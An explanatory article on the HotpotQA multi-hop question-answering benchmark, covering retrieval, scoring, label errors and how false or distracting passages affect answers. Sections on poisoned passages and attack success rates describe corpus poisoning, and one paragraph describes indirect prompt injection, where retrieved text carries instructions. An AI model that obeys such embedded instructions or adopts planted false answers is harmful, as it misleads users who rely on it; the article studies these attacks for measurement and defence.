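# HotpotQA: Multi-Hop Question Answering over Wikipedia and Its Sensitivity to Misleading Passages

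## Questions that need two passages, and systems that look them up

HotpotQA is a collection of about 113,000 questions on topics in Wikipedia, each with a short reference answer. Crowd workers wrote the questions so that answering each one would require facts from two articles. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HOTPOTQA*, presented the collection as a test of whether a computer system can combine information across documents, because most questions in earlier sets could be answered by matching them to one sentence or a few neighbouring ones. Researchers have since also used it to measure how removing, altering or inserting text in what a system reads affects its answer.

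Yang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about the Seattle rock band Mother Love Bone. It asks for the former band of the member who died just before "Apple" came out. Answering it requires the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles. In the paragraph on Mother Love Bone, two consecutive sentences identify Andrew Wood as the frontman and show that he died days before the scheduled release of the band's debut album, "Apple". The first two sentences of the paragraph on the album "Return to Olympus" show that the answer is Malfunkshun, which made only that album and whose lead singer was Andrew Wood, "later of Mother Love Bone".

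Each of these two steps is a hop, and a question whose answer requires facts from two or more passages is a multi-hop question. Wood is the bridge entity, the person, place or thing that links the two passages, which the question usually does not name. The crowd worker wrote the question from two paragraphs, called its gold passages, and marked the necessary sentences, called its supporting facts. This question has five supporting facts, the four above and one that introduces Mother Love Bone as an American rock band. Most HotpotQA questions are bridge questions like this one. The rest are comparison questions, which name both entities, for instance by asking whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams.

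The meaning of "hop" varies by dataset: it can be a step between documents, between sections of one document or between single facts. *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) offers a definition that covers all of these. Given a question and a set of texts, a multi-hop system should return an answer if some subset of more than one text entails it, and otherwise report that the question can't be answered from those texts. The texts in that subset, put in order, form a reasoning chain, and each step along the chain is a hop.

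Read strictly, this definition requires that two texts together be enough to answer a question, but not that both be necessary. The Mother Love Bone question is an example. Someone who saw only the "Return to Olympus" paragraph would learn that Malfunkshun's singer later joined Mother Love Bone and died in 1990, and could guess the answer without reading about "Apple". Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, use the term "reasoning shortcut" for reaching the answer while skipping a hop.

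### Finding passages and reading them

Wikipedia has millions of articles, too many for a model to read for every question, so most systems use a retriever to select a few passages and a reader to answer from them. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) introduced the modern form of this design with DrQA, whose retriever passed five articles to its reader. HotpotQA has a setting for each step. In the distractor setting, the system receives ten paragraphs, including both gold passages, and mainly has to read. In the full-wiki setting, it has to search the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

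The older way to search is to match words. TF-IDF, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Karen Spärck Jones in 1972, multiplies each word's share of the words in a passage by a rarity weight. This weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the number of passages in the collection to the number that contain the word. In a collection of five million passages, using base-10 logarithms, a word found in 50 passages has a weight of 5, and a word found in half of them has a weight of 0.3. A match on "Malfunkshun" therefore counts for much more than a match on "band".

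BM25 refines the same idea. In the form given in *MultiReQA* (2020), each question word adds to a passage's score the amount

IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L_avg)),

where IDF is the rarity weight, f the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L the length of the passage, L_avg the average length, and k₁ and b adjustable constants. As f grows, the fraction levels off towards k₁ + 1, so a passage gains little by repeating a word many times. The length term keeps long passages from winning merely because they contain more words.

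Word matching fails when a question and a passage express the same thing in different words. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings, where the useful passage has the word "villain". Their dense retriever uses one neural network to turn each passage into a vector of 768 numbers and another to do the same for the question. It scores each passage by the dot product of the two vectors. In training, the networks learn to score a passage that answers the question higher than other passages, so that "bad guy" and "villain" end up close together. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the answer appeared in the retriever's top 20 passages for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25.

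BM25 beat dense retrieval on one of the five datasets that Karpukhin and colleagues tested, SQuAD, where crowd workers wrote questions while looking at the passage. Karpukhin and colleagues suspected that the workers had reused the passage's words. HotpotQA's question writers also had the paragraphs in front of them, so dense retrieval should have a smaller advantage there than on search queries. More recent comparisons on multi-hop questions show dense retrieval ahead of BM25, though not always by much. In *StratRAG* (2026), the largest gap was 0.046 on a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1. A harder problem for both methods is that bridge questions don't name the bridge entity. A combined retriever in *StratRAG* placed 88% of the gold passages for comparison questions in its top two results, but only 67% for bridge questions.

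The number of passages given to the reader is called k. Karpukhin and colleagues had values of 20 to 100 in mind, while 5 and 10 are common in current experiments. A larger k makes it more likely that both gold passages reach the reader, but it also lets through more passages that aren't gold. The usual retrieval measures differ in how they score a two-passage question. Top-k accuracy, which Karpukhin and colleagues used, counts a success if any retrieved passage contains the answer, so the "Return to Olympus" paragraph alone would be enough. Recall at k, as *Association Is Not Similarity* (2026) applies it to HotpotQA, is the share of gold passages retrieved, so it would be 0.5 with that paragraph alone and reaches 1 only with both.

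In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model writes its answer with the retrieved passages in its input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. One version of their system processed the k retrieved passages separately. It computed the probability of an answer given each passage, weighted it by the retriever's confidence in that passage, and added up the k results. Each term in that sum uses only one passage, so none can combine the two gold passages. Systems now generally place all k passages in a single prompt, as Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) describe in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*. This lets the model connect the gold passages, but it can also connect a true passage with a false one.

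A RAG system can draw on what the model retained from training as well as on the retrieved passages. Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions in Natural Questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model used the passages, which complicates every experiment that changes the passages and measures the effect on the score.

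### Exact match and F1

HotpotQA takes its two answer scores from *SQuAD* (2016). Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is 1 if the answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words, regardless of their order. Suppose the reference is "Tata Consultancy Services" and a system answers "Tata Consultancy". Both words of the answer occur in the reference, so precision is 1. The answer contains two of the reference's three words, so recall is 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 1 × 2/3 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 0.8, while EM is 0. Each score for a dataset is the average over its questions.

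Exact match is strict even for people. Human answers on SQuAD's test set scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and most mismatches came from optional words. F1 can be too lenient, which matters when false text is involved. In one of Jiang and Bansal's examples, the reference answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper" and the false answer is "World's Best Defender". The false answer shares two of three words with the reference, so it earns an F1 of 0.67.

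Language models that reply in whole sentences do badly on both measures, and many recent studies instead check whether the reply contains the reference answer. For example, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, accept "George Washington" where the reference is "Washington". Scores from this check are not comparable with exact-match scores.

### Four kinds of unhelpful passage

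Another of Jiang and Bansal's examples is the question of where the singer Sachin Warrier's former employer has its headquarters. One gold passage gives the employer as Tata Consultancy Services, and the other gives that company's headquarters as Mumbai. A further passage in the reader's input could cause problems in four different ways.

| Kind of passage | Example for this question | Is Mumbai still the only answer the passages support? |
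|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | A paragraph about a river | Yes |
| Similar but compatible | A different Indian technology company has its headquarters in Delhi | Yes |
| False | Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters in Delhi | No |
| Containing an instruction | Text that directs the model to give a certain reply | Yes, but the text is a command and not evidence |

Irrelevant passages and compatible look-alikes are both distractors, because neither answers the question and the original answer stays correct, but they don't all lower accuracy equally. Amiraz and colleagues measured how distracting a passage is by showing a model only that passage and computing the probability that the model would answer when it should have declined. They then tested seven open models from 2024 on Natural Questions, placing passages of known strength beside the gold passage. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B,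 scored 81.1% with the gold passage alone, 80.1% with a weak distractor added, and 75.2% with a strong one. Across all seven models, strong distractors lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points. The irrelevant passages that retrievers ranked highest were also the most distracting, so better retrieval does not by itself remove the problem.

Irrelevant passages can still affect a model's answers if the model is told to rely on them. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, told a small Llama model to answer only from the supplied passages, then supplied true but unrelated ones. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs. When it had no passages and was allowed to use its own knowledge, it answered correctly 83.7% of the time. The study used only one model and 37 distinct questions, but the uniform result leaves little doubt about the instruction's effect in that set-up.

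A compatible look-alike tests reading, because all the passages can be true together and the text is enough to determine the answer. A company in Delhi that never employed Warrier is irrelevant to the question, so a model that answers "Delhi" has confused the two companies.

A false passage about Tata Consultancy Services is different because it contradicts a gold passage. Careful reading will reveal the contradiction but not resolve it. To prefer Mumbai, the model needs something beyond the two sentences, such as its own memory, the number of passages on each side or the reliability of their sources. If it is told to answer only from the passages, and the only passage on the point is false, following the instruction produces the wrong answer. Fasolino attributes the damage in experiments on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, largely to tying the model to its evidence in this way. A false passage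 that an attacker has planted in the corpus to support a chosen answer is usually called a poisoned passage.

A single name can separate a passage that merely resembles the gold passage from one that contradicts it. Jiang and Bansal copied the gold passage and changed Mumbai to Delhi, which alone would have given the question a second, conflicting answer. They then changed the company's name too, so the altered passage no longer answered the question. A score on "misleading passages" means little unless the reader knows whether the experimenters made that second change.

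Passages that contain instructions exploit a different weakness, which is that a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same stream of text. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) is an early paper on this technique, called indirect prompt injection. NIST, the US standards institute, includes it among the attacks on generative AI in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). A model could judge every factual claim in a passage correctly and still fail by obeying the instructions in it.

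### Attack success and lost accuracy

The standard measure for poisoned passages is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. Lost accuracy is the fall in the share of correct answers under attack. The two can differ widely. For example, a system might answer 80 of 100 targeted questions correctly from clean passages. Under attack, it might give 50 correct answers, 15 that match the attacker's choice, 10 other wrong answers and 25 refusals. Accuracy would then fall by 30 points, but the attack success rate would be only 15%.

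Fasolino's measurements show the same divergence in practice. With one, two and three altered passages in its input, the model lost 35.7%, 54.0% and 72.0% of the answers it had previously gotten right. The share of answers that repeated a false value rose from 10.8% to 23.5%, then fell to 15.2%, while refusals reached 62.9%. Counting only the false values would therefore make three altered passages look less harmful than two.

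Refusals can make a defence look more effective than it is, because a refusal counts as a failed attack. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out that a defence can bring the attack success rate close to zero by declining most questions, and that none of the papers it reviews reports refusal rates.

Most studies count an attack as successful if the reply contains the attacker's words. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the source of a widely used attack, found that this method came close to human judgement. But a reply such as "Mumbai, although one passage has Delhi" contains both answers, so a word search counts it as both correct and a successful attack. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) scored the same HotpotQA replies with a word search and with a language model acting as judge. With one poisoned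 passage per question and no defence, the attacker's words appeared in 60 of 100 replies, while the judge found that 35 endorsed the attacker's answer and was uncertain about 9 more.

Some of those replies might have appeared without any attack. On a yes/no question, the attacker's answer is the wrong option, so a model that errs will give it anyway. Dahal and Xiong therefore also record the reply to each question from the clean corpus, and count the attacker's answer as newly induced only if the model did not give it before the poisoned passages were added.

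## How HotpotQA was built and how it is scored

In 2018, Yang and colleagues thought that none of the existing large question-answering datasets could train a system to combine documents and show its evidence. Each SQuAD question is about a single paragraph. TriviaQA supplies several documents for each question, but its makers collected them by automated search for existing questions and answers, so a question may need only one of them. QAngaroo does aim at multi-hop questions, but its makers generated them from a knowledge base, a database that stores facts as relations between entities, so the questions can only concern relations in that database. Knowledge bases are also incomplete, and a single sentence may state what the database expresses in two steps. All three datasets supply answers for training without identifying the sentences that justify them.

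### From hyperlinks to questions

In pilot studies for HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues gave crowd workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs and found that most sets were unsuitable for meaningful multi-hop questions. They therefore used Wikipedia's hyperlinks to find pairs of related paragraphs. They extracted every link in the first paragraph of every article from a copy of English Wikipedia dated October 1, 2017, and built a directed graph with an edge from article *a* to article *b* wherever the first paragraph of *a* links to *b*.

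For example, a link from Radiohead to Thom Yorke makes it possible to ask, "When was Radiohead's singer and songwriter born?" The subject of *b*, here Yorke, is usually the bridge entity, but not always. In the Mother Love Bone question, the two paragraphs are about a band and an album, and Andrew Wood, who connects them, is the subject of neither.

Many links are poor starting points for a multi-hop question. Many articles link to a country but have little else in common with it, and few crowd workers can write a good question about a technical subject such as the internet protocol IPv4. Yang and colleagues therefore restricted *b* to a curated set of pages. They drew up 591 categories from Wikipedia's lists of popular pages, tested sample pairs from each, and kept the categories in which a multi-hop question was usually possible.

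For comparison questions, Yang and colleagues compiled 42 lists of similar entities, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and paired two entities from the same list. Some of these questions have to be yes/no questions so that answering them requires both entities' articles. In their example, "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" can be answered from the Iron Maiden article alone, but asking whether the two bands come from the same country requires both articles.

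The collection program chose a linked pair with 75% probability and a pair from a list otherwise. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then wrote a question about the two paragraphs, gave the answer and marked the supporting facts. Bonuses went to the workers who produced the most questions, or the most per hour. In a sample of 100 answers, 30 were people, 13 groups or organisations, 10 places and 6 "yes" or "no".

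### Which questions reached the test sets

The workers produced 112,779 valid questions, which Yang and colleagues sorted by difficulty in two passes. They first read about 3 to 10 questions from each of the most productive workers, who together had written more than 70% of the data. If an overwhelming share of a worker's sample required only one paragraph to answer, they put all of that worker's questions into a split called train-easy. Because this pass sorted questions by worker, single-hop questions by other workers stayed in the rest of the data.

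In the second pass, Yang and colleagues trained the baseline model on two thirds of the remaining 94,690 questions, tested it on the other third, and rotated the thirds until they had tested it on every question. The 60% that it answered correctly and with high confidence became train-medium. They divided the other 40% at random into four splits.

| Split | Questions | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
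| train-easy | 18,089 | Mostly single-hop | Training |
| train-medium | 56,814 | Multi-hop, answered confidently by the model | Training |
| train-hard | 15,661 | Hard multi-hop | Training |
| dev | 7,405 | Hard multi-hop | Development |
| test-distractor | 7,405 | Hard multi-hop | Testing |
| test-fullwiki | 7,405 | Hard multi-hop | Testing |

The development and test sets thus contain only questions that a 2018 model failed to answer confidently, which lowers scores. The baseline matched the reference answer exactly on 44% of the development set. If it had also correctly answered the 60% of questions that were removed, it would have scored about 78% on an unfiltered sample (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 44). The filter lowers scores less for a later model with different weaknesses, so part of that model's lead over the baseline comes from how the test questions were chosen.

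The filter changed the mix of questions but did not select for more hops or make the passages harder to find. Questions that ask for an entity with two given properties made up 32% of train-medium but only 15% of the development set. By the team's own manual analysis, 93.3% of train-medium questions and 92.0% of development questions were multi-hop. A simple retriever ranked the gold passages about as well for train-medium as for the harder splits.

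Filtering out the questions that a model answers correctly probably also makes annotation errors more common in the sets that researchers use for testing than in HotpotQA as a whole. If a question's reference answer is wrong, a model that reads well will not match it, so the question tends to stay in the set. Suppose that 4 of every 100 questions have wrong reference answers, and that the model matches none of those but answers 60 of the others correctly. Removing those 60 leaves 40 questions, of which 4, or 10%, have wrong reference answers.

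### Two official settings and a common variant

For the distractor setting, Yang and colleagues found eight distractors per question by a TF-IDF search on bigrams (pairs of adjacent words), with the question as the query. The distractors therefore share words with the question, but they aren't chosen to resemble the second gold passage of a bridge question, whose subject the question usually doesn't name. Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026), in *XHotpotQA*, a version of the data with passages translated into many languages, count 21 questions in the development set that have no distractors.

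In the full-wiki setting, the search covers more than five million paragraphs. Yang and colleagues told workers to write out the full names of entities, so most questions are unambiguous even without their paragraphs. The two settings have separate test sets because the distractor files would otherwise reveal the gold passages for the full-wiki test.

Many current studies use neither setting exactly. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026), a study of how speech-recognition errors affect RAG, uses a common method. It samples 1,000 development questions and pools their gold passages and distractors into one small corpus. In *GRASP* (2026), which introduces a search agent, such a pool holds 9,811 passages, about one for every 500 in the full-wiki corpus. Search is much easier in a pool this small, so the scores are not comparable with full-wiki scores.

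### What kinds of reasoning the questions need

Yang and colleagues classified 100 questions from the development and test sets by hand.

| Type of reasoning | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a bridge entity, then look up a fact about it (Type I) | 42% | Which team does the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic play for? |
| Compare two entities | 27% | Did the bands LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members? |
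| Find the entity that has several properties (Type II) | 15% | Which former Pittsburgh Pirates player had the nickname "The Cobra"? |
| Infer a property through a bridge entity (Type III) | 6% | In which city is a Marine Corps unit located, given the air station where it is based? |
| Combine more than two supporting facts in other ways | 2% | Which other towns merged into the ward that gave the retailer Yodobashi Camera its name? |
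| Single-hop | 6% | |
| Unanswerable | 2% | |

These shares are rough because they come from a sample of only 100 questions, and the sorting depended on what the team considered necessary for an answer. In the Type II example, "The Cobra" alone nearly identifies the player. Later researchers tested models on one passage at a time and found that far more than 6% of questions can be answered without the second passage.

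A false statement in the first passage can lead a system to the wrong second passage only in Types I and III. For a comparison question, a system can find each passage without using the other.

### Scoring the answer and the evidence together

Besides exact match and F1 for the answer, HotpotQA has the same two scores for supporting facts, computed on sentences instead of words. Precision is the share of the system's chosen sentences that the worker also marked, and recall is the share of the worker's sentences that the system chose. The joint score multiplies the two kinds of precision and the two kinds of recall for each question:

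P_joint = P_answer × P_support

R_joint = R_answer × R_support

Joint F1 = 2 × P_joint × R_joint / (P_joint + R_joint)

The earlier answer, "Tata Consultancy", has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3. Suppose the question has two supporting facts, and the system chooses both plus one unnecessary sentence. Supporting-fact precision is then 2/3 and recall is 1. The answer F1 and supporting-fact F1 are both 0.8. Joint precision is 1 × 2/3 and joint recall is 2/3 × 1, so joint F1 is 2/3, or about 0.67.

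Joint F1 depends on the kind of error as well as its size. If the system chooses two of a question's three supporting facts and no other sentences, supporting-fact F1 is again 0.8. But now both the answer and the evidence are incomplete, so joint precision is 1, joint recall is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and joint F1 falls to 0.62. An answer that shares no word with the reference gets a joint F1 of 0, however good the evidence. Joint exact match is 1 only if the answer and the whole set of supporting sentences are exactly right.

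### The 2018 baseline and the human scores

The baseline was a neural network similar to the leading SQuAD models of the time, with two added components. One classified the answer as "yes", "no" or a stretch of text, and the other estimated whether each sentence was a supporting fact. For the full-wiki setting, Yang and colleagues added a search step before the model. The search kept at most 5,000 paragraphs that shared enough words and bigrams with the question, then passed the ten with the highest TF-IDF scores to the model.

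| Test set | Answer EM | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint EM | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor | 45.46 | 58.99 | 66.62 | 12.04 | 41.37 |
| Full-wiki | 25.23 | 34.40 | 40.69 | 2.63 | 17.85 |

Most of the drop in F1 in the full-wiki setting came from bridge questions. On the development set, F1 on these questions fell from 59.09 with supplied paragraphs to 30.42 with search, while F1 on comparison questions fell only from 55.05 to 50.70. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of retrieving both gold passages.

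They also changed the model's training data and input, which gave the first measurements of what irrelevant text does to a reader on HotpotQA.

| Version of the baseline (development set, distractor setting) | Answer F1 |
|---|---|
| Full model | 58.28 |
| No training on supporting facts | 56.19 |
| No training on supporting facts, without train-easy | 55.12 |
| No training on supporting facts, without train-easy and train-medium | 43.61 |
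| Full model, only the two gold passages as input | 63.58 |
| Full model, only the supporting facts as input | 66.98 |

Removing the eight distractors raised F1 by 5.3 points, and removing the unneeded sentences from the gold passages raised it by another 3.4. The model still missed a third of the possible score, so in 2018 distraction was a smaller problem than reading a few relevant sentences correctly. Training on the easier questions also helped. Without train-easy and train-medium, the model had only 15,661 training questions and lost more than 12 points.

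To measure human performance, Yang and colleagues had at least three additional workers answer each of 1,000 questions from the development and test sets. They treated the original worker's answer as the prediction and compared it with whichever new answer gave the highest F1. The average F1 was 91.40 for the answer and 82.55 for the joint score. Joint exact match was only 52.30, mostly because people agreed less about which sentences were necessary.

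The gap between the human score of 91 and the baseline's 59 overstates the baseline's weakness at reading comprehension. The human answers came from the workers who had written the questions from the two gold passages, so they never had to pick those passages out of ten. Their answers were also scored against several acceptable answers from additional workers, while a system's official score depends on a single reference. Finally, the test set excluded the questions the baseline had answered best.

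The 2018 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Without any passages, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached an F1 of 53.2 and an exact match of 39.5% on the 1,000 questions in *GRASP*, well above the baseline's full-wiki scores. *GRASP* attributes this largely to the model's recall of Wikipedia. It describes HotpotQA as increasingly seen as nearly solved, yet its own agent, with search, exactly matched only 63.1% of the reference answers. Audits of the labels suggest that many of the other 37% are not failures of the agent, though some are.

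### Why many studies no longer score the evidence

Yang and colleagues encouraged researchers to report all the scores, and the leaderboard ranked systems by joint F1. Many later studies report only the answer scores. An early example is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which had a language model alternate between written reasoning and Wikipedia searches. It gave the model only the question and reported only exact match. *GRASP* reports exact match, F1 and the number of tokens used.

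Part of the explanation is practical. HotpotQA identifies each supporting fact by a title and a sentence number in its own files. A model that searches live Wikipedia or replies in ordinary prose does not produce these numbers. In *eval utils*, a HotpotQA scoring module on GitHub, a prediction without supporting facts cannot receive a joint score. Anyone can score answers on the public development set, but official test scores require a submission through the evaluation platform Codalab, according to the HotpotQA website.

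In *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) also question what the evidence scores measure. In their example, a system that answers correctly but leaves the sentence containing the answer out of its evidence earns a supporting-fact F1 of 0.5, although that evidence is useless to a reader. A system that answers wrongly and points to exactly the sentence behind its mistake can score 0, although this would let a user spot the error. A system deceived by a false sentence in a misleading passage therefore gets no credit for identifying that sentence as its source.

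Schuff and colleagues then measured how well the sentences a 2019 model chose explained its answers. About 12% of its answers did not appear in the sentences it chose. When they deleted up to four sentences that the model classed as irrelevant, 16% of its answers changed. They also built models that tied answers more closely to the chosen sentences. In a user study, these models made it easier for people to judge whether an answer was correct, though their joint F1 was lower (49.0 to 50.7, compared with 52.5).

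These are good reasons to distrust the joint score as a measure of explanation. But without the evidence scores, a study has only correct answers to go on, and these are weak evidence that a model used the passages.

### Wrong, outdated and overly narrow answers

HotpotQA's files have some technical defects. Barati and colleagues checked the 23,066 questions in train-hard and the development set and found a blank sentence in 137 records. In five others, the supporting-fact number pointed to a sentence that does not exist, such as number 902 in a five-sentence paragraph. Such errors are too rare to affect averages much. Awkward wording is more common. Because HotpotQA questions were often ungrammatical or unnatural, *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite them before using them.

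Exact match can also reject a correct answer because its wording differs from the reference. One question asks which Mexican and American film actress has Ethel Houbiers as her French voice. The reference is "Salma Hayek Pinault", so "Salma Hayek" fails. Yao and colleagues examined 50 failures from each of two methods using the language model PaLM-540B and found that 28% to 29% were correct answers that didn't match the reference exactly. The method that reasoned without searching scored 29.4%. Counting 28% to 29% of its failures as correct would raise its score to about 49%.

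*CRITIC* (2023), which had a language model check and revise its answers with search tools, separates differences in wording from mistakes in the data. It scored answers more leniently, accepting any with an F1 above 0.6. Among the first-draft answers that still failed, human reviewers found that 20% were correct but worded differently and 9% had a wrong reference answer. After the revisions, the shares were 37% and 10%, and another 2% had an outdated reference. Problems with the benchmark therefore accounted for 29% of the failures before revision and 49% after it. This share grows as systems correct more of their own errors.

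Whether a reference answer is outdated depends on where the system gets its information. The reference answer to the Diamond Head Classic question is the Sacramento Kings, the player's team in the 2017 text. A system that reads the supplied paragraphs will find that answer there, but one that searches today's Wikipedia or relies on a recent model's training may give a newer team and be marked wrong. Yao and colleagues encountered outdated labels because their model searched Wikipedia as it stood in 2022.

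The most thorough audit is by Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave a random sample of 250 HotpotQA questions, with their paragraphs, to a range of leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They rejected 66 questions as badly written or too open-ended to have a definite list of answers, and found wrong reference answers for 6 more, which together make up 29% of the sample. Cleaning the sample removed 91% of the errors that models had made on the original questions. These errors were counted after a language model had accepted equivalent answers, so differences in wording don't explain this figure.

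OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors on the 184 remaining questions, and 23 of the 24 model versions tested made four or fewer. So by January 2025, HotpotQA could no longer show which of the best models was better at reading supplied paragraphs that contained no false text.

Most of the rejected questions were ambiguous rather than mislabelled, so the 29% isn't a rate of wrong answers. Human agreement was also high in 2018, when Yang and colleagues took the best match between any two workers on each question and got an F1 of 98.77. High agreement is compatible with ambiguity, because two people can give the same answer to a question that has several. The audit was biased, however, because inspectors looked only at questions that some model had failed. A doubtful decision to reject a question could therefore only improve the models' scores, and inspectors missed any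 question on which every model agreed with a faulty reference answer.

In experiments with false passages, faulty reference answers usually make the measured drop in accuracy too small. If a system's sensible answer is already marked wrong before the attack, the attack can't lower the score on that question. The attack success rate is less affected because it doesn't use the reference answer.

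## Finding the second passage in all of Wikipedia

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat is protected by the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, a Congolese reserve. The paragraph on the reserve identifies the animal as the bonobo, and the paragraph on the bonobo gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. In the full-wiki setting, a system has to find both paragraphs among more than five million. The word "Lomako" leads to the first, but the second is harder to find because the question never says "bonobo" and shares few words with the paragraph about it. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) uses this question as its example of a failed TF-IDF search.

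Such failures were common in 2018. The search Yang and colleagues used placed about 56% of the gold passages for development questions in its top ten results, and the mean rank of a gold passage was 315. In a sample of 1,000 development questions, the mean rank was 304 for all gold passages but 98 for those containing the answer. So the passage a search misses is not always the last one in the chain.

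Retrieving more paragraphs barely helped. Min and colleagues used a reader built on BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, which read each paragraph separately. Its F1 rose only from 38.40 with ten retrieved paragraphs to 39.12 with 500. When they added the gold passages to the 500, F1 rose to 53.12, so even the top 500 results often lacked a passage the reader needed. The longer list also made reading harder, since the same reader scored 67.08 in the distractor setting, where it had both gold passages and only eight others.

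### Following links and searching again

The first passage usually names the bridge entity, so a system can use that passage to look for the second. It can do this by following hyperlinks, for example. The paragraph on the Lomako reserve should lead to the bonobo article even if the system hasn't identified the bonobo as the bridge entity.

In *DetouR*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared links with ordinary searches on HotpotQA's 5.2 million paragraphs, which contain 19.5 million hyperlinks. A BM25 search on the question alone found 66.6% of the gold passages. They then allowed five more searches, using either queries based on the meaning of the question and the evidence or queries naming pages linked from earlier results. For each type, they picked the five queries that found the most gold passages, which a real system could not do. Queries based on meaning raised the share found to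 76.7%, queries naming linked pages raised it to 85.8%, and a combination of the two raised it to 91.1%.

HotpotQA favours systems that follow links, because crowd workers wrote most of its questions from pairs of linked articles chosen by Yang and colleagues. However, Chen and colleagues found an even larger gap on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop dataset, where they had no hyperlinks and treated any mention of an article's title as a link.

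Multi-hop dense retrieval (MDR), a method from 2020, searches again without links. It first retrieves passages with a vector for the question, as ordinary dense retrieval does. For each promising passage, it then encodes the question and that passage together as a new vector and searches again. A pair of passages gets the score

score(p₁, p₂) = v(question) · v(p₁) + v(question, p₁) · v(p₂),

where v stands for the vector of the text in brackets. The second vector for the Lomako question includes the word "bonobo" from p₁, which brings it closer to the bonobo paragraph. The method keeps several candidates for p₁, so one bad first result need not ruin the search. In Wizwand's *Multi-hop Retrieval on HotpotQA Fullwiki (test)*, a compilation of published results, MDR retrieves exactly the right pair for 65.9% of questions, or 81.2% if a second model reorders the candidates.

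These ideas quickly raised full-wiki scores. Wizwand's *Question Answering on HotpotQA Full Wiki hidden (test)* lists 2019 F1 scores of 48.6 for GoldEn Retriever, which generated a new text query from its first search results, and 73.0 for a system that followed hyperlinks. The second score is more than twice the 2018 baseline's.

### Alternating reasoning and search

A language model can also generate the next search query. In IRCoT (Trivedi et al., 2023), the model writes its reasoning one sentence at a time, and each new sentence becomes the next query. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its search queries separately.

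For the Lomako question, such a loop might start with a search for the reserve, which returns the paragraph saying that it protects bonobos. The model notes that the animal is the bonobo and that its former name is still missing. It then searches for "bonobo former name", finds "pygmy chimpanzee" in the second paragraph and stops. In IRCoT, the second query would be the whole sentence about bonobos and the reserve, so the word "Lomako" might bring back the first paragraph too. If the model misidentified the animal as the okapi, the second search could return an accurate paragraph about the wrong animal. A false document in the first search could cause the same error.

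Whether the loop helps depends on the model. In *GRASP*, a single search with Gemini 3 Flash gave an exact match of 57.2%. IRCoT reached 67.8% with the same model, though some of this gain may come from its different retriever, HippoRAG2, which searches a graph of facts extracted from the passages. *RE-Searcher* (Fu, Mei et al., 2025) reports the opposite result for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. It scored 18.3% without searching, 29.9% with one search and 13.3% with IRCoT, so the loop can hurt a model that reasons badly between searches.

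More searches can even reduce what the reader sees. To answer correctly from the passages, the reader usually needs both gold ones, and the chance of this is the product of two shares:

P(both reach the reader) = P(both retrieved) × P(both kept, given that both were retrieved).

The second factor matters because a loop retrieves more passages than the reader receives. One common way to choose among them is reciprocal rank fusion. In the version that Chen and colleagues tested, a passage gets 1/(59 + r) points for each result list in which it appears at rank r. A passage ranked tenth in two lists therefore gets 2/69, or 0.029, which is more than the 1/60, or 0.017, for a passage ranked first in only one. This rule favours passages that appear in several lists, but the bonobo paragraph might appear in only one.

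Across four search agents, Chen and colleagues found that 22% of follow-up queries on HotpotQA nearly repeated an earlier query. These repeats mostly returned passages the agent had already seen, which gave those passages more points. For ReAct, the share of questions with both gold passages in the reader's input peaked after two or three searches and then fell by 5.6 points. The share kept rising when Chen and colleagues instead took passages from each search's results in turn. Their method replaces repeated queries with searches for linked pages and uses links to choose what the reader sees. It raised exact match on HotpotQA by an average of 1.4 points, a small gain given how many missing pages were one link away.

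### Training a model to search

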